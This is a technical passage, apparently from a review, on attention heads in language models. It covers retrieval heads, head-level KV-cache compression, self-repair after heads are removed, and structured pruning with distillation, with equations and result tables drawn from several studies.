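The score depends on where a head attends, not on what it outputs. It also can't separate retrieval heads from induction heads. When the model has just written "sandwich", an induction head attends to the token that followed "sandwich" in the needle, which is the token the model should write next. This attention raises the head's score, although Wu and colleagues argue that the two kinds of head have different functions.

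The search for retrieval heads used about 600 tests on each model, covering three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in the text. A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score was at least 0.1.

### A similar share in small and large models

Wu and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, with 6 to 34 billion parameters. They also tested Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative MLP layers in each block and uses only some of them for each token. In every model, about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, and between 45% and 73% scored zero.

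Models mostly kept the same retrieval heads after further training. The retrieval scores of a base model and its descendants correlated above 0.8, whether developers had trained the descendant on longer texts, turned it into a chatbot or converted it into a mixture of experts. The correlation between models from different families was below 0.1.

If the share of heads that are retrieval heads stays constant, larger models have more of them. Yi-6B has 1,024 heads and Yi-34B has 3,360, so 5% would be about 51 heads in Yi-6B and 168 in Yi-34B. Even if the share fell from 6% in the smaller model to 3% in the larger, the number would rise from about 61 to 101. Because the number of heads that must stay grows along with the total, there is no reason here to expect the prunable fraction to rise with size on tests that need retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues didn't test models with hundreds of billions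 of parameters, so applying this to them is an extrapolation.

The exact share also depends on the cutoff. Ma and Okazaki kept a cutoff of 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B but used 0.05 for Qwen3-8B and two Olmo 3 models, after trying several values. They found that retrieval is concentrated in fewer heads in some model families than in others.

Head width also affects long-context retrieval. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters that differed only in how they divided their attention layers into heads. The table gives averages over three training runs, and its head counts include only heads that can attend to the whole text. RULER, the long-text test, is scored out of 100.

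| Numbers per head | Total heads | Retrieval heads | Share | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.2 |

The number of retrieval heads hardly changes as the total number of heads falls, so their share more than triples. The share is therefore not always constant. But Tokui and colleagues note that most open model families keep the head width fixed and add heads as they grow, so this effect probably doesn't distort the comparison between Yi-6B and Yi-34B.

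### What breaks when retrieval heads are missing

When Wu and colleagues masked a model's 50 highest-scoring heads, its needle test score fell below 50 out of 100 in every model they tested this way. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. Wu and colleagues describe 50 heads as about 5% of the total, which is right for a model with 1,024 heads, but it's only 1.5% of the heads in Yi-34B. Masking the same number of heads in each model therefore can't show whether larger models are more fragile.

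The models failed gradually. When only the strongest retrieval heads were masked, the answer often included part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park, because weaker retrieval heads still copied some of it. With more heads masked, the models began to invent answers. One version of Llama-2-7B fluently recommended going to the beach, which had nothing to do with the needle.

Retrieval heads also matter for more realistic tasks. Masking them in Mistral-7B-Instruct lowered its score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect.

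Wu and colleagues then gave the same model exam questions from MMLU, mathematics problems from GSM8K and questions from MuSiQue that require combining several facts. Masking retrieval heads barely affected performance when the model answered directly, but significantly reduced it when the model reasoned step by step. Each step has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps, and the masked model missed important details. The result for direct answers is probably most informative on MMLU, since a 7B model that can't write out its working is likely to do badly on GSM8K even with no heads masked.

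This helps explain why pruned models do much better on multiple-choice tests than on written mathematics. Retrieval heads would look redundant on a test that models can answer directly from memory.

Ma and Okazaki found further evidence for what these heads do by training Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads masked. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, its average on a set of long-text tests rose from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.2 when they masked other heads instead. In Qwen3-8B, where retrieval scores are less concentrated, masking random heads worked slightly better at this length.

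### Keeping the full cache for only some heads

The KV cache is a major cost of working with long texts. *RACE* (2026) gives its size in bytes as

$$M = B\,L\,S\,H_{kv}\,(d_k + d_v)\,b$$

for $B$ texts of $S$ tokens each, $L$ layers, $H_{kv}$ sets of keys and values per layer, keys and values of lengths $d_k$ and $d_v$, and $b$ bytes per number. For one text of 100,000 tokens, Llama-2-7B needs

$$1 \times 32 \times 100{,}000 \times 32 \times (128 + 128) \times 2 \approx 52.4 \text{ GB}$$

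*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reduces memory use by keeping the full key-value cache for only some heads. The others, called streaming heads, keep only the first few tokens, which serve as attention sinks, and the most recent ones.

To choose the heads, Xiao and colleagues ran full and short-memory attention side by side and mixed the outputs:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{short}$$

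DuoAttention hid ten random passkeys in a long text, asked the model to repeat them, and trained only a value $\alpha$ for each set of keys and values. This value sets how much weight full attention gets relative to attention limited to the first and most recent tokens. The training kept the model's final representations close to those of the intact model while penalizing large values of $\alpha$. After 2,000 steps, the heads with the highest values kept their full cache.

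Llama-2-7B, which doesn't use grouped-query attention, needed a full cache for 25% of its heads to match its normal performance on the needle test. Llama-3-8B, which does use it, needed a full cache for 50% of its sets of keys and values. The other heads stored only the first 64 tokens and the most recent 256. The table shows the memory saved for one text of 100,000 tokens.

| Model | Sets of keys and values | Full cache | Share kept in full | Reduced cache |
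|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 52.4 GB | 25% | 13.2 GB |
| Llama-3-8B | 256 | 13.1 GB | 50% | 6.6 GB |

In Llama-2-7B, the streaming heads together take up only about 0.13 GB. The cache shrinks to roughly a quarter of its original size, but the largest drop in total memory that Xiao and colleagues measured was 2.55-fold, or 1.67-fold for Llama-3-8B, because the model's weights also take up memory and this method doesn't shrink them.

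Grouped-query attention raises the required share because, as *PeekKV* (2026) explains, the model can free a cache entry only when every head in the group discards it. Suppose 15% of heads need distant tokens and these heads are scattered at random among groups of four. The chance that a group contains at least one of them is $1 - 0.85^4$, so about 48% of groups need a full cache. This could explain much of the difference between the two models, although they also differ in other ways.

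Both shares are far above the 3–6% that Wu and colleagues found. Their suggestion that it might be possible to discard most of the cache for all the other heads now looks too optimistic. Xiao and colleagues count any head that significantly changes the output when it loses access to distant tokens, whether or not it copies them word for word.

Halving Llama-3-70B's cache left its MMLU score at 79.4% and lowered its score on a programming test from 47.9% to 47.1%. Both tests are short, so they don't show whether the larger model needs full caches for a smaller share of its heads when processing long texts.

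### How the required share depends on the task

In *Cache Me If You Can*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025) measured how much cache Llama-3.1-8B needs to keep at least 90% of its normal performance. They added up the entries in memory over the whole run and divided by the total for full attention. Their method, PruLong, chooses heads by how well the model predicts the next token in long natural texts.

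| Task | Cache needed with DuoAttention | Cache needed with PruLong |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from retrieved passages | 49% | 37% |
| Learning from many examples | 49% | 38% |
| Recalling facts | 58% | 46% |
| Re-ranking passages | 69% | 61% |
| Turning web pages into tables | 87% | 83% |
| Planning a trip | 91% | 93% |

Accuracy depends heavily on which heads are limited to a short memory. With 70% of heads limited, the model scored 91.4% on the recall tasks when the heads were chosen with PruLong and 49.2% when they were chosen with DuoAttention. The intact model scored 95.2%. Trip planning still needed almost the whole cache with either method.

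Reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer, depend on somewhat different heads. In *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) chose heads by rewarding correct final answers. They cut the cache of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by 20–60%, depending on the model and task, with little loss. In two of the three models, limiting the memory of these heads hurt accuracy much more than limiting the same number chosen by DuoAttention. The model with seven heads per group was harder to compress than the two with four, as expected from the rule for freeing cache entries.

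With some extra training, fewer heads need the full text. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, kept the full cache for 15% of heads in versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with grouped-query attention. After about 600 training steps, the coding version scored 54.2 on LongBench and 85.5 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, compared with 53.8 and 86.2 for the original. The reasoning version still solved 26 of 30 problems in each of two mathematics competitions.

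The 15% isn't directly comparable with DuoAttention's 50%. Zhou and colleagues count individual heads rather than shared sets of keys and values, so the share of sets that must be kept in full could be higher. Their other heads also store the most recent 8,192 tokens, compared with 256 in DuoAttention. But an earlier training-free method that also gave 15% of heads full access still averaged 53.0 on LongBench. Its loss was larger than average on MuSiQue, where it scored 29.2, compared with 38.3 for the original model and 35.3 for Zhou and colleagues' method.

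*ChampionKV* (2026) describes methods that give each head its own cache budget instead of sorting heads into two groups. They base the budget either on importance scores computed in advance or on the head's attention to the current text.

### A short memory is different from removal

A head that needs only a short memory may still be indispensable. Let $w$ be the total attention weight that a head puts on tokens outside its short memory. If $o_{\text{near}}$ is its average value vector over the tokens it keeps and $o_{\text{far}}$ is the average over the rest, its full output is

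$$o = (1-w)\,o_{\text{near}} + w\,o_{\text{far}}$$

Once the distant tokens are gone, the softmax spreads their weight over the remaining ones and the output becomes $o_{\text{near}}$. The change is $w\,(o_{\text{near}} - o_{\text{far}})$. If $w$ is 0.02 and both averages have length 5, the change has length at most 0.2. Removing the head would remove its whole output, which has length about 5.

A head that needs little memory can still be essential. A previous-token head stores hardly anything, but induction heads can't find their matches without it. A retrieval head needs the whole text, yet may be unnecessary for questions the model can answer from what it learned in training. So the 50% of key and value sets in Llama-3-8B that work with a short memory can't be assumed to be prunable.

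Du and colleagues found that heads with a short memory still use it. They limited 80% of the key and value sets in a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on Math500, a set of mathematics problems. The model scored 40.6% with a limit of 80 tokens per set and 64.6% with a limit of 320. The unmodified model scored 80.8%.

### Rebuilding heads from one another

Another way to save memory is to store only some heads' keys and values and calculate the others from them. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this is often possible with two to five other heads, usually from the same layer. If $k_r$ is the key of reference head $r$ for some token, the estimate for a target head is

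$$\hat{k}_t = \sum_{r} k_r\,W_{r\to t}$$

where the matrices $W_{r\to t}$ come from ordinary linear regression on sample texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, five reference heads accounted for an average of 76% of the variation in another head's keys. In an untrained copy of the model, a single head accounted for less than 5% of the variation in another's keys, compared with a median of 57% after training. The similarity is therefore something that models learn.

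The paper then stored keys and values for half of the heads and rebuilt the rest. The table gives average accuracy on five tests.

| Model | Full cache | Half rebuilt | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7% | 45.8% | 9.9 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.5% | 54.0% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.6% | 58.1% | 5.5 |

These losses show that the models use some of the information that the predictions miss. The three models come from different families, so the table can't show whether size makes heads easier to rebuild.

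Keys are easier to rebuild than values. On a set of mathematics tests, rebuilding half of Llama-3.1-8B's keys lowered average accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 4.3 points for half of its values. This fits the earlier finding by Agarwal and colleagues that sharing attention patterns between heads in LLaMA-7B did far less harm than sharing values.

The regression also has to suit the task. On the programming test HumanEval, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.4% with its full cache. With half of the keys and values rebuilt, it scored 39.6% when the regression was fitted on code and 20.1% when it was fitted on mathematics problems. Heads that predict one another well on one kind of text may carry different information on another.

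## How the rest of the model compensates, from a 7B Chinchilla model to the Pythia family

Self-repair, in which other components make up for a removed one, can make an important head look redundant. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, by Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, finds that on a task that requires copying a name from the prompt, the smaller models tested make up for all of the damage, while the larger ones make up for less than half. This result doesn't support the idea that larger models tolerate so much pruning because they repair more of the damage.

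### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logits come from the final representation, which is the sum of the model's starting code for the current token and everything its components have added. The model divides this sum by a number $S$ proportional to its length, a step called normalization. If component $i$ adds the vector $c_i$, and $u$ is the learned vector for a possible next token, that token's logit is

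$$z = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i u^\top c_i$$

A component's direct effect is its own term in this sum, $u^\top c_i/S$, calculated for the correct answer. Its total effect is how far the answer's logit falls when researchers remove the component and let every later component respond. Self-repair is the gap between them:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect}$$

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, because the rest of the model compensates for the other 0.3.

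This measure suits heads that write the answer themselves, but it reveals little about heads that only supply information to later heads, such as previous-token heads. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. Since removing a layer can also disrupt later ones, they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

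In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add much more to the answer's score, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This was named the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less when the attention layer that had promoted the answer was missing.

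In the middle layers, where repair was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The amount restored was nearly proportional to the missing layer's direct effect, and at layer 23 a linear fit explained 92% of the variation. Attention layers did much of the repair when the missing layer was early, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers.

Researchers had earlier seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout caused it. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

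### Normalization and noise

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads instead of whole layers. They tested Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters on ordinary text. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The models partly repaired the loss of many heads in later layers.

Some of this repair requires no response from any component. Removing a head usually shortens the final representation, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ becomes $S'$ and the removed head had direct effect $d$, normalization alone changes the answer's logit $z$ by

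$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z - \frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$, so a 2% change in length repairs 0.19, or 38% of the direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they regard as rough. On a single token, it can restore many times the direct effect, so they capped each token's value at 100% before averaging. The size of the effect also depends on how researchers remove the head. For one head in Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero shortened the representation on every token they examined, compared with 91% of tokens when they replaced it with the head's output on other text. Pruning sets outputs to zero, so part of a model's tolerance of pruning may be a by-product of normalization.

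Some of the compensation also comes from individual neurons in the MLP layers. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda removed a head near the end of the model and looked at the 11,008 neurons of the last MLP layer. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

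Repair also varied widely from token to token for the same head, and sometimes it exceeded the loss, so that removing the head raised the answer's score. The neurons involved changed too. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has one clean explanation. They found it in models of different sizes but didn't test whether the share of the loss that is repaired rises or falls with size.

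### Copy suppression and backup heads

Much of what researchers know about repair comes from a task called indirect object identification. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, three name-mover heads do most of the copying, while other heads lower the score of the correct name.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what one of these opposing heads does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head detects that prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism explains 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. On the name task, the head makes the right answer less likely, but not by enough to change the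 model's answer.

When the name-mover heads are missing, copy-suppression heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less. McDougall and colleagues found that two such heads account for 39% of the repair on this task. Backup heads attend less to a name that the name-mover heads are already copying. When the name-mover heads are missing, the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its score.

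Compensation can hide nearly all of the damage from removing attention heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Removing all three name-mover heads lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

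A search that removes heads one at a time is therefore likely to underrate both groups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can receive the same score as an irrelevant head on any measure computed from the intact model or from single removals. Their method first removes the name-mover heads, then ranks the other heads by how much their importance grows. It ranked a backup head above an ordinary head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that left the name-mover heads in place.

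In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that what looks like a response to damage is often opposition that was there all along. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the judgement. Instead of deleting these neurons, they weakened their signal step by step and measured what later units contributed to the correct judgement. The contribution roughly followed a straight line:

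$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and $-1$ for the opposite signal. A unit with $E_0 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = -0.3$ contributes $-0.2$ in the intact model and $0.1$ when the signal is gone. The unit responds to the signal by the same rule in both cases, although the change in its contribution looks like compensation.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, of which 68 had a clear slope, negative in 52 cases. They had chosen units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so these proportions may not be typical. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. One reason may be that Ahmad and colleagues reversed a signal instead of removing it, which need not shorten the representation. If their account holds more widely, a model whose components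 normally oppose each other less also has less repair available.

### Dividing the damage into parts

Gupta and colleagues compared repair across six Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same text in the same order, and all rank the correct name above the incorrect one on at least 99% of the prompts. The researchers identified each model's retrieval heads using a version of Wu and colleagues' score adapted to the name task. They found 98 in the smallest model and 389 in the largest, about a quarter of the heads in each.

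They then removed the retrieval heads with the largest direct effects and divided up the result as follows:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

The deficit $D$ is the combined direct effect of the removed heads on the margin. The harm $H$ is how far the margin falls when they are removed. The release $R$ is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract after the removal. The backup response $B$ is the net change in the direct effects of all the other heads and the MLP layers. The term $N$ accounts for the change in final normalization.

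The equation holds by definition, because $N$ is whatever the other terms leave over. The experiments measure the size of each term. In GPT-2 XL, for example, removing the top ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Release supplied 0.32 of this and the backup response 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. Positive harm doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer, since the correct name can lose part of its lead and still come first.

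### Repair in six sizes of Pythia

The top ten heads contribute between 1.3 and 3.7 logits depending on the model, so removing ten from each wouldn't be a fair comparison. Gupta and colleagues instead estimated the effect in each model of removing heads that together contributed 0.5 logits. The 410M model repairs about 0.55 logits, so its margin rises slightly. In the 12B model, the margin still falls by about 0.38 logits.

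Part of the difference comes from copy suppression. In the intact 410M model, copy-suppression heads take away about 1.1 logits, or about 25% of the final margin. In the 12B model they take away only 0.2 logits, or about 5%, so damage can release much less suppression. After this release, about 27% of the deficit remains at 410M and nearly 90% at 12B.

A second experiment used 2,000 new prompts and deficits of about 0.8 logits. The researchers chose the heads beforehand, using other prompts. The table shows the results in logits, with the backup response split between heads and MLP layers. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of the deficit that the model repaired.

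| Model | Deficit | Suppression released | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Harm | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
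| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

At 410M, the other heads' response offsets about 80% of what remains after release, but at 12B it offsets only about 9%. The decline is abrupt. The three smallest models repair the whole deficit or more, but the share drops to 46% at 2.8B and is the same at 6.9B and 12B. The number of heads also jumps from 384 at 1.4B to 1,024 at 2.8B, so the drop could partly reflect how the designers divided the models into heads.

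The source of the repair also differs among the small models. Release accounts for most of the repair at 410M but none at 1B or 1.4B, where other heads account for nearly all of it, so fading copy suppression can't explain the whole trend. The largest drop between consecutive sizes is in the response of the other heads, which falls from 0.75 logits at 1.4B to 0.09 at 2.8B.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models may first overstate the copied name and then use suppression to correct the excess, which could explain why suppression might weaken with size. They applied the model's final scoring step to the representation after each layer and measured the margin between the correct name and the other name. In the four smaller models, the average margin rose above its final value partway through and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked at the end. In four models with usable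 saved versions from training, the excess and the suppression broadly developed together. But the excess disappears when the researchers compare the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name.

### What happens when the other heads can't respond

Larger models can still have backup heads even when the net response is small. In another test, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads but forced the main backup heads to keep producing their normal outputs. Any extra harm would show that the backup heads had been compensating. At 12B, this added 0.30 logits of harm, although the net response of all the other heads had been only 0.07. The extra harm was 0.15 at 410M and peaked at 0.84 at 2.8B, so it did not decline steadily with size.

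With the copy-suppression heads also held fixed, the harm in the three largest models exceeded the original deficit. At 12B, the harm was 1.02 logits and the deficit was 0.85. These models still depend on other heads adjusting to the damage, although most of the loss remains after they adjust.

One possible explanation is that responses in larger models partly cancel out. A single head supplies 90% of the positive response in the 1B model, compared with 34 heads in the 12B model. When that many heads change at once, some may help the answer while others hurt it. Gupta and colleagues haven't tested this. If it's right, the larger models have plenty of backup activity, but it is less well coordinated on this task.

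### OPT, 4-bit weights and pruning

Gupta and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on OPT models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The share of the deficit left after release again rose with size. At 6.7B, the remaining deficit slightly exceeded the original because the copy-suppression heads subtracted a little more after the damage. This comparison covers only release, and both the smallest and the largest OPT models still showed substantial total repair. The results therefore support the finding about suppression better than the claim that total repair shrinks.

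They also damaged the retrieval heads by quantization, rounding the heads' weights to 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In Pythia, the harm rose from 55% of the deficit at 410M to 91% at 12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, it rose from 41% at 125M to 98% at 6.7B.

The trend is the same as for removed heads, but the amounts repaired differ. Pythia-410M repaired its whole deficit when the heads were removed, but less than half when their weights were rounded. Two of the Pythia models also never reached the intended deficit of 0.5 logits, even with many heads quantized. Quantizing a model normally means rounding the weights of all its layers, including the parts that do the repairing, so these percentages don't predict how much a quantized model would lose in practice.

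The pruning test gives the least support to the idea that larger models are more fragile. Gupta and colleagues removed half of each model's heads, always sparing the copy-suppression heads. When they chose the heads at random, average repair stayed around zero and showed no steady trend with size. They then searched up to 200,000 random choices for the three that removed the most top-ten retrieval heads. With these "unlucky" choices, repair was positive at every size but shrank as the models grew.

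Random pruning probably leaves little repair to measure because it removes many of the heads that would have compensated. The trend appears only when pruning happens to remove the heads that matter most for the task, which methods that rank heads by importance are designed to keep.

### Why weaker repair can coexist with more prunable heads

Bansal and colleagues report that OPT-66B can lose about 70% of its heads with little loss of multiple-choice accuracy, even though weaker repair should make larger models look less redundant. The two results are compatible, partly because Bansal and colleagues removed the heads with the lowest importance scores, while Gupta and colleagues removed the ones that contributed most to the answer. A large model may have many heads that contribute little and also lack good substitutes for the ones that contribute most.

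The tests also differ in sensitivity. At 12B, the harm of 0.58 logits is about 13% of a normal margin of 4.3, so the correct name would usually still score higher. A test that counts only right and wrong answers would therefore show little or no damage. Several such losses could add up, but a multiple-choice score might not change until the margin was almost gone.

The amount of repair depends on more than size. The 7B Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the lost score in its middle layers, while Pythia-6.9B restored 32%. The first figure comes from removing whole attention layers on factual questions and the second from removing retrieval heads on the name task, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Training may also matter. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that a model became better at repairing the loss of one name-mover head with further training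 on the name task. The larger Pythia models also had fewer training tokens per parameter than the smaller ones, which could affect how well they repair damage.

It is also unclear whether opposition between components weakens with size on other tasks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers in five of seven model families partly reverse what the previous layer added. They report that this persists across model sizes. When they removed the previous layer's contribution from a layer's input, the layer often added some of it back, most strongly early in the model. This looks like self-repair, though they caution that a separate mechanism may be responsible.

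Gupta and colleagues tested only short sentences built from 30 templates, and only one trained model of each size. Their error bars cover variation between prompts, so they don't measure how much repair would vary between training runs of the same model. The largest model has 12 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as OPT-66B. The share repaired is the same at 6.9B and 12B, so the results give little indication of whether it would fall further, level off or recover in a model the size of OPT-66B.

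## Removing heads and attention layers to build smaller models, up to 405B parameters

Engineers who want a model that is cheaper to run can train it again after pruning instead of relying on self-repair. NVIDIA used this approach to turn Llama-3.1-405B into a model with 253 billion parameters and about half as many attention layers, which scores about as well as the original. The extra training makes such results useful for deployment but harder to interpret as evidence of redundancy.

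The usual method is structured pruning, which deletes whole heads, MLP units or layers instead of scattered individual weights. The matrices that remain are smaller and run faster on ordinary hardware. Engineers score the units, delete the lowest-scoring ones and then retrain the model, usually by distillation. In distillation, the pruned model (the student) learns to match the next-token probabilities of the original (the teacher). *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the method to a Polish language model, minimizes the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

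$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_s) = \sum_k p_t(k)\,\log\frac{p_t(k)}{p_s(k)}$$

Here $p_t(k)$ and $p_s(k)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token $k$. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and about 0.23 when the teacher assigns two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and the student assigns them 0.6 and 0.4.

### What grouped-query attention does to the choice of unit

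Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. The first two groups look like this:

```
keys and values 1  →  heads 1, 2, 3, 4
keys and values 2  →  heads 5, 6, 7, 8
```

The first set is freed only if heads 1 to 4 are all deleted. The table gives the savings in one layer, calculated from the model's dimensions.

| Change | Heads lost | Parameters saved | Share of the layer's cache saved |
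|---|---|---|---|
| Delete head 2 | 1 | 1.0 million | none |
| Delete heads 1 to 4 | 4 | 5.2 million | 1/8 |
| Merge the two sets of keys and values | 0 | 1.0 million | 1/8 |
| Delete the attention layer | 32 | 41.9 million | all |

The group is therefore the natural unit to delete when saving memory, but each deletion removes four heads. If three of them do nothing useful and the fourth is a retrieval head, the engineer has to keep all four or lose the retrieval head. Merging two sets of keys and values avoids this choice, but the merged set must then serve eight heads rather than four.

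### Pruning the top layers without retraining

In *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, Liu and Liu (2026) delete the query and key matrices of every head in a model's top layers. Without them, a layer can't compute attention weights, so each token receives only its own value. Leaving out the usual normalization step, the layer turns a token's representation $x$ into

$$x' = x + \alpha\, x W_V W_O$$

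where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the layer's original value and output matrices and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Starting at the top, Liu and Liu tried 11 values of $\alpha$ for each layer and kept the one that gave the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text. They changed no weights.

In Llama-3.1-8B, they did this to the top eight of the 32 layers, which contain a quarter of the heads. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

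| Test | Intact | $\alpha$ fixed at 1 | $\alpha$ chosen by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 58.7 | 64.8 |
| Average of six multiple-choice tests | 65.6 | 60.4 | 64.0 |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 70.6 | 12.4 | 61.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.7 | 1.3 | 36.2 |
| Average of five written-answer tests | 43.1 | 3.4 | 31.1 |

Rescaling matters most when the model writes its answer. From the top layer down, the chosen scaling factors were 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0, so in three layers the best setting was to add nothing. Liu and Liu explain that averaging values across tokens changes the length of the resulting vector, so a layer that skips the averaging must correct for this. Attention sinks may partly explain why the best factors are so small, since replacing a dormant head's tiny output with the token's own full-sized value would add far too much.

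Even with rescaling, the average score on the five written-answer tests fell by more than a quarter. The score on one long-prompt code completion test fell from 68.7 to 14.5. Still, four other pruning methods that removed a quarter of the heads did worse on the written-answer tests, with average scores between 12.6% and 20.6%.

Which layers are pruned makes a large difference. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, pruning the bottom eight layers instead of the top eight lowered the multiple-choice average to 32.7%, which is no better than guessing. The method deletes only 3.3% of the model's parameters but cuts the time needed to process 65,536 tokens by 16.7%.

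Liu and Liu also ran the search on Llama-3.1-70B, where the best value was zero in six of the top eight layers. That could mean attention is easier to remove from the larger model's top layers. But eight layers are a tenth of its depth and a quarter of the smaller model's, and they report no test scores for the pruned 70B model.

### Minitron and the case for keeping heads

NVIDIA removed much more from its Minitron models and then put them through distillation. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) started from Nemotron-4 15B, which has 32 layers with 48 heads each. They scored each head by the magnitude of its output on 1,024 samples of text, and scored MLP units and dimensions of the representation by their activations. For an 8-billion-parameter version, they listed 15 possible shapes, some with 32 heads per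 layer and some with 48, and retrained each briefly.

The shape chosen for Minitron 8B keeps all 48 heads per layer but narrows each MLP layer from 24,576 units to 16,384 and the representation from 6,144 numbers to 4,096. After retraining on 94 billion tokens, about 1% of the 8 trillion used for the original model, it scored 63.8% on MMLU and 51.3% on GSM8K. The original scored 66.6% and 48.5%. Minitron 4B, which has only 24 heads per layer, scored 58.6% and 24.1%, but its MLP layers and representation are also much narrower, so its lower scores can't be attributed to the missing heads alone.

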